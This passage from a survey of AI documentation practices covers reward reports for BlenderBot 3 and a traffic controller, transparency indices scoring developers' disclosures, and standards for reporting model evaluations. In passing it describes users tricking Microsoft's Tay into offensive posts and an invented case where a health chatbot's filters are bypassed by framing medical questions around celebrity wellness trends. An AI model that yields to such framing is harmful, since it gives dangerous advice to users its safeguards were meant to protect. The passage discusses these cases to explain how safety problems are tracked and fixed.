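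The cadence and triggers set when the report is reviewed, while the model's retraining schedule belongs under data flow. A designer could therefore promise to review the report every six months and still retrain the model every week. A reader has to combine the two parts to get something close to a full update policy.

### The BlenderBot 3 report

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. People could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could select a reason for a thumbs-down, such as that the message was off topic or rude. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would retrain the model on this data in large batches rather than continuously.

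Gilbert and colleagues had trouble establishing BlenderBot 3's objective. Their report describes a chatbot that should keep up a conversation, learn from feedback and stay within safety limits. It lists thumbs votes as a performance metric, but describes the reward as based on minimising safety risk. Pleasing users and minimising risk can conflict. BlenderBot 3 changed the subject whenever its filters flagged a message as unsafe, and a chatbot that did this constantly would be very safe but would annoy its users. They also warned that Meta might change its priorities after launch and that some measures of success remained undecided.

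For the offline evaluations, Meta paid crowdworkers to hold 15-message conversations with the chatbot and rate its replies. BlenderBot 3 scored about 46% for showing knowledge, compared with 23% for BlenderBot 2, but it was no more consistent than its predecessors.

The section on evaluation validity is the most useful part of the report because it gives reasons to distrust both the crowdworkers' ratings and the users' votes. Crowdworkers agreed with users on 70% of the messages that users had liked and 79% of those they had disliked. Their reasons for disliking a message often differed, with crowdworkers tending to find it off topic and users more likely to call it rude.

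Users also gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of messages. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people voted only on exceptionally good or bad messages, in which case the chatbot could be much worse than the votes suggested. They also thought 15 messages might be too few to show how it behaved in longer conversations.

The maintenance part mostly lists things Meta had not made public. Meta had said it would retrain the model, but not how often, and its criteria for when and why were unclear. Gilbert and colleagues could only guess that a scandal might trigger retraining, like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had tricked into posting offensive messages. They also asked how Meta would weigh users' votes against crowdworkers' labels, and how its filter for trolls would keep up as trolls changed their tactics.

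By January 2023 there were no updates to record in the changelog. Gilbert and colleagues used most of it to describe OPT-IML, a different Meta model. Shuster and colleagues had promised to release new snapshots and compare them with earlier ones, which is part of an update policy, but gave no dates.

### What happened when Meta retrained it

Meta later retrained the model and published some of the missing answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on conversations with BlenderBot 3. The experiments used more than 227,000 conversations from August 5 to November 17, 2022.

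Gilbert and colleagues were right to distrust the users' votes. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 2.2% of the chatbot's messages, but crowdworkers judged 16.9% of a sample to be bad. Users marked 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, compared with 1.1% for crowdworkers. Live conversations averaged 22.9 messages, about 50% longer than the crowdworkers' test conversations.

Thumbs-down votes were also less reliable than the earlier figure of 79% suggested, while thumbs-up votes were more reliable. In this larger sample, crowdworkers agreed with about 90% of thumbs-up votes but only about half of thumbs-down votes.

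Xu and colleagues also compared users' votes with crowdworkers' labels by training several reward models to recognise good messages. A model trained on about 94,000 free user votes was right 80.7% of the time, while one trained on about 23,000 paid crowdworker labels was right 88.8% of the time. Using both, after removing votes from users who seemed unreliable, raised the figure only slightly, to 89.2%.

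The effect of retraining depended heavily on how Meta used the data. In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, adding everything users had typed to the training data lowered its score from 83% to 79%. Training it on its own past replies, after a reward model had sorted them into good and bad, raised the score to 90%. The same reward model did the scoring, so the comparison probably favours the second method. But people who evaluated the full-sized model also preferred the retrained version, and rated 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

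The researchers also retrained the separate filter that blocked unsafe messages. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses unsafe messages or flags safe ones. The original filter scored between 80 and 94 on four public test sets but only 51 on messages from live use. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the filter was running during live use, so any unsafe messages that users saw were ones it had already missed. After retraining, its score rose to 98 on the live data but fell from 86 to 79 on one public set of adversarial messages.

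Facts like these belong under data flow, evaluation validity and the changelog in a reward report. Meta's researchers could supply them because they had access to the conversations. Gilbert and colleagues, working outside the company, identified the right questions but could not have answered them.

### A changelog with something in it

To show what a complete report might look like, Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary deployment of Project Flow, a real research project on using reinforcement learning to control traffic. In their scenario, a controller recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars near a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley, in California, so that traffic stops and starts less often. Caltrans, the state's transport department, runs it. The report gives the exact reward, which with the designers' chosen values is:

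reward = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of traffic in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap, in seconds, between self-driving car i and the vehicle in front. The controller gets the highest reward when traffic moves at 25 metres per second and every self-driving car keeps a gap of at least one second. If traffic slows to 20 metres per second and two self-driving cars follow half a second behind the vehicles in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 = 19.9. The slow traffic lowers the reward by 5 and the two small gaps together lower it by 0.1. The controller has another reason to avoid small gaps, because a crash ends the simulation and, with it, any further reward. A city official could still ask whether the balance between speed and gaps is right.

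Nothing in the formula concerns diesel vehicles, which become the main problem in the changelog:

| Entry | What happened | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (October 8, 2020) | The designers had tested the controller only in simulation | Drafted the first report |
| 0.2 (January 1, 2021) | The trial on real roads began | Agreed to retrain the system and hold a review about every six weeks |
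| 0.3 (February 14) | Performance fell short of the simulation's predictions | Extended the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrained the controller |
| 0.4 (April 1) | Caltrans reported that the controller was holding up diesel vehicles | Added diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but left the reward alone |
| 0.5 (May 15) | Far fewer diesel vehicles were using the exit | Made no other substantial changes |
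| 0.6 (June 12) | Residents complained about diesel vehicles, noise and pollution in nearby streets | Called an emergency meeting and set up a taskforce |

This is exogenous feedback. The controller measured traffic only at the motorway exit, so it missed the vehicles that moved to residential streets. On the oversight metrics alone, the fall in diesel congestion at the exit in May might have looked like good news. When the complaints arrived, officials used the changelog to connect them with the behaviour that Caltrans had reported ten weeks earlier. A new model card for each version of the controller would probably not have helped them, since the problem was outside the tested area.

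Even in this invented case, keeping a record did not make the agencies act. They knew about the diesel problem in April but left the reward unchanged until residents complained. Some of the triggers for a new report are also vague. A "significant" shift in an oversight metric should prompt one, but the agencies decide between themselves what counts as significant.

Gilbert and colleagues also compiled a changelog for a real system, the film recommendation website MovieLens, which a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. The changelog shows, for instance, that MovieLens once ranked films only by how much it predicted a user would like them, and that from version 4.0 it gave recent popularity a weight of 10%. The Minnesota group had already published a history of its project, which most companies have not done for their chatbots.

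### Uptake and objections

Since then, no developer appears to have published a reward report for its own language model. In January 2026, Gilbert and colleagues' website for the format was still advertising for interns to help build it out, and it named no developer that had adopted the format. Abraham and Bucknall cite reward reports as an existing format, but their evidence on nine model providers and seven hosting services came from system cards, model cards, technical reports, changelogs and similar pages. A developer may still keep a reward report internally.

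One objection to reward reports is the work they take. The Project Flow report takes ten pages to describe one motorway exit, and it contains errors. In one section the diesel problem first appears in entry 0.3 of the changelog, but the changelog has it in entry 0.4. The report also divides an hour into steps of 0.2 seconds and gets 1,800 steps, when the answer is 18,000. A company with dozens of models will find it hard to keep its reports consistent if the inventors of the format could not do so with a short, imaginary one.

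People write less when they modify a model than when they create one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that when someone adapts a model on Hugging Face, the new model's card is about 5,000 characters shorter than the original's. About 30% of the cards for adapted models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Many people on Hugging Face share models for free, but a laboratory that can produce a 300-page system card can also write a few paragraphs about its plans for updates, so the effort required is not a convincing reason for the largest developers to leave them out.

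Companies may also want to keep their training data and reward models secret from competitors, and a full account of the reward and the data flow could reveal a lot about both. The maintenance part is much less sensitive. A competitor would gain little from learning that a company reviews its chatbot every three months, or would do so sooner if complaints doubled. Developers unwilling to complete the whole template could still publish this part.

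The dependence on developers' cooperation is harder to overcome. Gilbert and colleagues had an unusually favourable case in BlenderBot 3, because Meta released the model's weights and code and answered their questions, but they still could not say when Meta would retrain it. Outsiders writing the same kind of report about a closed commercial model could describe the product and test its behaviour, but they would have to guess at the objective and the retraining schedule.

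A legal duty to publish would not necessarily solve this. Mehta and colleagues compare AI documentation with the environmental impact statements that a 1970 US law introduced for major projects. Agencies had to respond to every public comment, which made their decisions more open, but the statements often served to justify projects rather than hold anyone to account. Mehta and colleagues also discuss China, where companies must file information about their algorithms with the government. Two scholars who read part of the filing for the social network Weibo's "hot search" list found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. Developers could fill in a compulsory reward report just as vaguely, with changelog entries such as "improved quality and safety".

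### Later proposals for documents that change

Mehta and colleagues also criticise reward reports, although Gilbert co-wrote their paper and Mehta had helped to write the BlenderBot 3 report. They argue that reward reports do not track a system's performance on key metrics over time. A changelog can record that the designers retrained a chatbot in March without showing whether its error rate rose or fell. Mehta and colleagues suggest repeating a standard set of tests and adding the results to each new version of the report. They would follow the example of HELM, a benchmark that puts different language models through the same scenarios and measures seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. They would also sort users' comments by the same measures. This would fix a real weakness, but if a developer retrains on the comments and reports the same tests each time, the chatbot's scores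 may gradually improve more than the chatbot does.

*Blueprints of Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, contains a more detailed proposal, the Hazard-Aware System Card. It tracks safety problems the way software companies track security flaws. The card lists each known problem under a permanent identifier, with the safeguards against it and the version in which the developer fixed it.

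In the example, users of an imaginary health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team notices a rise in complaints and thumbs-down votes, and gives the problem the identifier ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make the filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and add an instruction to the system prompt. The developer publishes version 1.3 of the card with the date, the identifier, a summary and a list of the parts that changed. The model's weights stay the same, so a card about the model alone could have left out the update.

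The example changelog is easier to follow than the one for Project Flow, but it has gaps. It goes from version 1.0 to version 1.2 with no mention of 1.1. According to the entry for version 1.2, engineers adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster and this affected no safety components, but the entry includes no test results to support that. The incident report for version 1.3 is behind an internal link.

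*Blueprints of Trust* also addresses the objections about cost and secrecy. Software would generate most of the card each time the developer builds a new version, using records that engineers already keep, and could block a release if the card lacked required information. The developer could produce a full card for its staff and a shorter one for the public, which would describe the system's design and main hazards but leave out the exact prompts that defeat its filters.

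Automation works well for version numbers, dates and test scores, and it makes an unrecorded update less likely. It is much less useful for explaining why the developer chose an objective, what it expected from an update or what would make it retrain the model again, because somebody has to decide those things and write them down. The Hazard-Aware System Card also changes when the developer releases a new version or fixes a hazard, and nothing in the build process will detect diesel vehicles moving to another street while the software stays the same. A developer could combine the two designs by recording each change automatically and having people write a short section on objectives and future plans.

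In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) propose a kind of "dynamic" documentation that updates the template for model cards rather than the individual cards. They collected about 1.6 million cards from Hugging Face and compared their headings and vocabulary with a draft standard for documenting models, so that its maintainers can revise it to match what developers write. This could help a template keep pace with new technology. But Bajcsy and Keyrouz define best practices as common practices, and if few developers describe their plans for retraining, a template that follows common practice would have no section for them.

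## Surveys of what published documentation contains

Several research groups have surveyed developers' published documents, usually by listing the things a developer could disclose and recording whether each one is there. The results show which topics developers tend to leave out. They can also show a trend, but only if the researchers keep the list and the scoring the same from year to year.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

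The most detailed of these surveys is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses a change log for the model.

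The researchers asked 23 companies for a report on each company's flagship model, and seven sent one. The researchers wrote reports on six others themselves from public information, since a survey without companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would have been much less useful. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and these exchanges raised the scores by nearly 10 points on average.

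A score depends partly on how much work a company puts into the survey. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. A company writing its own report can include information it has never published, such as an organisation chart. The seven may also have been more open to begin with. On six indicators based on things anyone can find, such as downloadable weights, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

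The average overall score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risk when they build a product on it. IBM also followed the researchers' sample answers closely, so some of its lead may come from knowing what the scorers wanted. The researchers disclose that the Stanford centre that hosts the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the results.

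### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed several parts of the survey over that period, so the rise and fall may not mean that companies disclosed more and then less.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024 but changed most of them for 2025. Nine stayed the same, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old indicators, and 55 are new. Some are stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have after pretraining. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

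The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures accounted for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

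The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, 5 or 6 points less than in 2024. The change in companies therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 17-point fall, and the new indicators could account for some of the rest.

Individual companies' scores still changed a lot. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The best evidence that some companies became less open comes from comparing what they wrote about the same topic in different years. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers when it released a new version of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, although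 its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. So several large developers probably did disclose less, but the drop in the average is a poor measure of how much less.

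As of July 2026, the December 2025 edition was the latest on Stanford CRFM's page. Its scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and developers have since replaced them. The next edition will be much more informative about the trend if the researchers keep the new indicators.

### Versions, change logs and repeatable tests

A few of the Index's indicators help to answer whether a reader could connect a published test to a particular model, or repeat the test later. The results for these are:

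| What the company discloses | Companies that scored a point |
|---|---|
| A change log | All 13 |
| A protocol for naming and retiring versions | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer |
| The quantization of the model that customers use | IBM and probably about six others |
| Capability tests, by the time of release | All except Midjourney |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | AI21 Labs and IBM |
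| Risk tests, by the time of release | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | IBM |
| Tests of whether safety measures work | Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safety measures | None |
| Overlap between training data and test data | None |

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Wan and colleagues do not list the companies that disclosed it, but IBM must have disclosed it, because it earned all eight points for release practices. The 13 companies together earned 72 points in that category, and subtracting the points for the other seven indicators leaves about seven for quantization.

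The change log point is the easiest in the table to misread, because it covers only whether a log exists. xAI earned it despite scoring only 14 points overall, and a company could earn it with a log that omits changes to the system prompt or safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard covers more directly whether an outsider can trace a particular change to the model in use.

Six companies had no public protocol for versions: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. All six had change logs, so their customers could read about some past changes but did not know how the company would name the next version or when it would withdraw the current one. A hospital that has spent months testing a model may care more about when it will be withdrawn than about the record of past changes.

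The figures on repeating tests are low partly because the standard is strict. The 2025 edition requires a company to publish the code and prompts for an evaluation, since small details in how a test is run can change the score. OpenAI and Anthropic both published risk results but did not meet this standard. For others to repeat a test, the company would also have to keep the tested snapshot available, because the same code could give a different result on its successor.

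None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their models' training and test data overlapped. A model trained on test questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. The overlap can also grow after release if a developer retrains the model on newer internet text that includes test questions posted since the last version. The model's score could then rise without any improvement.

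Companies also disclosed little about how people use their models. They earned 25% of the available points for usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did more than most by publishing an analysis of one million conversations. Without such data, outsiders have trouble judging whether a company's tests resemble the way customers use its models.

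### Model cards on Hugging Face

An early large survey of model cards on Hugging Face, by Liang and colleagues (2024), covered about 32,000 cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies to argue that cards concentrate on performance, while the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often thin.

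*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers a much smaller sample of 100 cards but also grades how much detail they contain. For each of 11 topics, it records whether a card gave details, only mentioned the topic or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Many that covered safety or bias did so superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, or how to understand what happens inside the model.

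The paper says coverage of safety topics is often below 50%, but among the figures it gives, only interpretability is that low. Even so, the gap between technical and safety information is large, especially in the amount of detail.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Someone who wants to compare the limitations of 20 models therefore has to work out where each developer listed them. Researchers who survey the documentation have the same problem, and may miss information if they search for only one heading.

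Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Because anyone can download the weights of such a model, its original developer usually cannot see or control how people use it, and the model card may be the only warning those users get.

Of these 500 models, 498 had a card, but the cards' contents varied a lot. There were explicit licences for 425 of the models and safety-specific fields for 376, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model.

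To measure safety coverage, Chae and colleagues searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. They found terms for information security for 288 models, terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and terms for harmful bias for 183. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it can count a card as covering a risk when the card only warns that the model might produce harmful content, even if nobody tested how often it does. Chae and colleagues say such warnings often come without a test procedure or any observed failures. The share of cards with useful safety information is therefore probably well below 75%.

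A survey of cards can also miss information that a developer published elsewhere. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and counting the policy would have almost doubled the share of models with one. Leaving it out still seems reasonable, because someone who downloads a model and reads its card would not learn that the policy exists.

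Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords, and those for Qwen had few. All 500 models were popular, so this finding provides little evidence about how their cards compare with those of models that hardly anyone uses.

The cards were especially weak on where a model's behaviour comes from. Many developers train a new model partly on text from an older one, or use an older one to judge its answers. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. The new model may inherit the older model's behaviour, including what it refuses to discuss. If someone later discovered a dangerous flaw in the older model, people using the newer one might not know to check for it.

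### Why xAI came near the top and at the bottom

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. For each item on their list, the system searches the web for the developer's documents, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

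This is hard to reconcile with the Index, in which xAI came joint last and Meta scored 31. Much of the difference comes from the choice of items. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and 15% to data. A third of the Index's points, 34 in all, concern the resources that go into a model, and xAI earned at most three of them. The two groups also looked at different documents. Mamirov and colleagues' review of leading models included Grok 4.1, for which xAI wrote at some length about refusals and resistance to attacks, while the Index covered the earlier Grok 3.

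Some of the difference may also come from mistakes by the software. Wan and colleagues tried a similar search agent on the six companies for which they had to write reports. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. Mamirov and colleagues set the scores by a vote among the language models. They ran the system on many kinds of model, which shows that it can handle different formats but not that an expert would give the same scores. They also report 23 items to score, but their scoring table lists 36.

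The Index is therefore a better guide to how companies rank. But the trial of the search agent shows that human surveys can miss published information too. Wan and colleagues added the agent's useful finds to their reports, which would otherwise have recorded some published information as missing.

The scoring scheme that Mamirov and colleagues use gives little weight to information about updates. Naming the model's version is worth 2 points out of 100 and explaining how it developed from earlier versions is worth 1, so a developer could omit both and still score 97. Their results are more useful for individual topics. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests of deceptive behaviour, 124 of the 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of the 200 for child safety.

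### Safety results for Chinese models

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a narrower count. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

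SemiAnalysis could match safety results to a specific model for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no results that it could match to a model. Requiring a match is sensible, because a company's general statement that it tests its models does not help a customer choose between two of them.

Only nine of the 31 releases had results available at or before launch. Results for the other 22 came out after launch, too late to inform a decision about whether to adopt the model on the first day. Most surveys of documentation do not record this delay, although the Index requires companies to publish their capability and risk tests by the time of release.

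The 3.6% figure might be quite different if it covered only flagship models from 2026. The nine companies released an average of about 95 models each, so the total probably includes many small models and minor variants, and developers elsewhere often publish little about those too. The count also goes back to 2021, before most developers published detailed safety tests for language models.

The figure also can't be used to compare disclosure by Chinese and American companies, because it covers no American companies. The Index allows a rough comparison. Out of five points for information about risks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba earned one and zero, respectively. Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, Google and Meta earned one each, and xAI earned none.

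SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have run tests without publishing them, a limitation that applies to all of these surveys. A missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, or published it somewhere the researchers did not look. The first case calls for more testing, while the other two call only for better reporting of existing results.

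A published result may also be wrong, like the health scores that OpenAI corrected in its card for GPT-6 Astra. A survey that checked only whether the card reported health results would have given it the same mark before and after the correction. To find such an error, somebody has to repeat the test or at least examine how the developer ran it, and the Index suggests that few companies publish enough for an outsider to do so.

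### Where the surveys agree

The surveys of the Index's companies and of Hugging Face used different methods, but both found that developers publish more about a model's capabilities than about its risks. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published capability tests by the time of release, but only four published risk tests. On Hugging Face, nearly every card in the sample of 100 had evaluation metrics, while about a third had nothing on safety evaluation.

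Information about a model's origins is also scarce. In the Index, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Chae and colleagues found that developers also say little about the older models that shaped a new one. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, whereas Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the Index's four points for basic information about the model.

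There is much less evidence about plans for updates, because the surveys hardly cover them. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise their documents after a major change to a model, but they examined each set of documents only once, so they could not measure how often developers make such revisions. To measure that, researchers would have to compare copies of the documents saved before and after a model changed.

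None of the Index's 100 indicators covers when a company plans to retrain a model, what would make it do so sooner or which tests it would repeat afterwards, so IBM could earn 95 points without publishing any of this. The closest indicators are those for a versioning protocol and for a roadmap of future models, features or products. Nine companies had such a roadmap, but a company could announce new products without mentioning that it will retrain its current model.

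## How well offline evaluations describe a model in use

Surveys of documentation measure how much developers publish about their tests, but not whether the results match what users experience. To judge that, a reader has to know exactly how the developer ran each test and how the test differed from live use.

### What a reader needs to repeat a test

Suppose a card reports that a model scored 62% on a biology test. An outside researcher who wants to repeat the test on next month's version needs to know how the score was produced, and so does a customer who wants to rely on the score without running the test.

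In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the details that should be reported about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a checklist of 28 criteria, each with a minimum standard and a stricter one for full credit. Most of the criteria would suit other offline tests equally well. The table lists the details that matter most for repeating a test, all but the last taken from STREAM.

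| Detail | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Which version it tested, which safeguards were active, and whether customers get the same version |
| Prompts | How it wrote the prompts, with examples where possible |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the number of answers per question, and any limits on time or length |
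| Tools | Any search engine, database or other software the model could use |
| Scoring | The form of the answers, where the answer key came from, and who or what graded them |
| Runs | How many times it ran the whole test |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure for each score |
| Overlap with training data | Whether the model could have seen the questions in training, and how the developer checked |

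A score can mislead readers if the developer leaves out a single setting, such as the number of attempts per question. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and the developer generates five independent answers and keeps the best, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A reader who saw only the 83% would greatly overestimate how often a single answer is correct. For a test of dangerous knowledge, though, 83% may be the more relevant figure, because an attacker can keep trying.

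STREAM uses an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, to show how a developer can report which snapshots it tested. The developer gives a time stamp for each version it tested and identifies the one it released. For full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version would also have to estimate how much that version's abilities differed from the released model's.

Scoring details matter partly because developers modify public tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, to require open-ended answers when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, but the change means that o3's score can't be compared directly with scores on the original. If a language model grades the answers, the developer must give an example of its grading instructions to earn full credit. It must also state whether it checked the grades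 against those of human experts or another automated grader and, if so, how well they agreed.

In STREAM's example of good reporting on uncertainty, Apex 2.7 averages 47.3% over ten runs of the whole test, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the score depends on the choice of questions. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and those questions are a sample of the thousands the developer could have asked, the interval is roughly 40% to 60%, and repeating the same 100 questions may not narrow it much.

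STREAM's checklist has no item on overlap between test questions and training data, and none of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed it. A developer could search its training data for the test questions and report the model's score with and without the questions it finds.

STREAM lets developers leave out details that are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about modifying a virus, if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. Because STREAM covers only the reporting, a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, but a reader would at least have enough information to see that the test was bad.

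Evaluators should also say when a test result would stop applying. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they list what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning, a change to the system's components or a new setting for its use. They would also state whether they plan to repeat the test and, if so, when or after what event. A developer about to rewrite a system prompt could then check which of its published results the change would invalidate.

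An audit card also covers topics such as the testers' expertise, their access to the model, and how the developer chose and paid them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 to 2 points. The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. Expiry conditions count towards the score for what was evaluated, but a report could earn a point there just by describing the purpose of its tests, so the scores do not show how many reports included an expiry condition.

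### How the mix of requests changes the failure rate

A developer can run a test correctly, report it in full and still leave readers with the wrong idea about live use, because users may send a different mix of requests from the one in the test. The relationship is:

live failure rate = Σ (share of requests of type i × failure rate for type i)

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If 10% of conversations are long, the live failure rate is:

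0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If 40% are long, it is:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

The second rate is about three and a half times the first, although the model is the same. A developer that tested only short conversations would correctly report 0.1%, about a sixth of the first live rate and a twentieth of the second.

An update can improve a model's test results and still lead to more failures in use. Suppose the developer reduces the failure rate for long conversations from 5% to 4%, while the rate for short ones stays at 0.1%. The same update gives the chatbot a better memory, which encourages people to talk to it for longer. If the share of long conversations rises from 10% to 40%, the overall failure rate in use rises from 0.59% to 1.66%. A new card would show only that the failure rate had fallen for long conversations and stayed the same for short ones.

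Readers can do this calculation themselves if the card gives a separate failure rate for each type of request. A tutoring company that expects mostly long conversations could put its own share of each type into the formula, though for a new product it would have to guess those shares. The calculation is another reason for disaggregated evaluation. For a chatbot, the useful categories may be conversation lengths, languages or tools as well as groups of people.

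The formula also works only if test requests of each type resemble live requests of that type. A "long" conversation might have 20 messages in the test and 200 in practice. Meta's paid testers, for example, held 15-message conversations with BlenderBot 3, while the chatbot's users had conversations about 50% longer on average.

### A card with live results

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier does one narrow task, so it suits the original model card template. The card has separate sections for offline evaluation, demographic performance, online evaluation and testing by partner companies. Another explains how to interpret precision in the online evaluation.

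A classifier's precision is the share of the images it flags that are abusive, and its recall is the share of abusive images that it flags. Precision depends heavily on how common abusive images are. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and also flags 1% of harmless images. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is about 99%. On a website where one in 10,000 images is abusive, a million uploads would include 100 abusive images. The classifier would flag 90 of them and about 10,000 harmless images, so its precision would be below 1%, although its error rates are the same.

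These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. ROOST, which makes free software for reviewing and reporting such images, praises OpenAI's card in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) for explaining why precision in live traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set. It describes the card as the first for a classifier of this kind.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images as the old tool with 48% fewer flags. Human reviewers would then have about half as many images to check. OpenAI also estimated that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to be abusive as those flagged by the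 old tool. The two estimates are consistent, since the same number of correct flags among 52% as many images gives 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9 times the precision.

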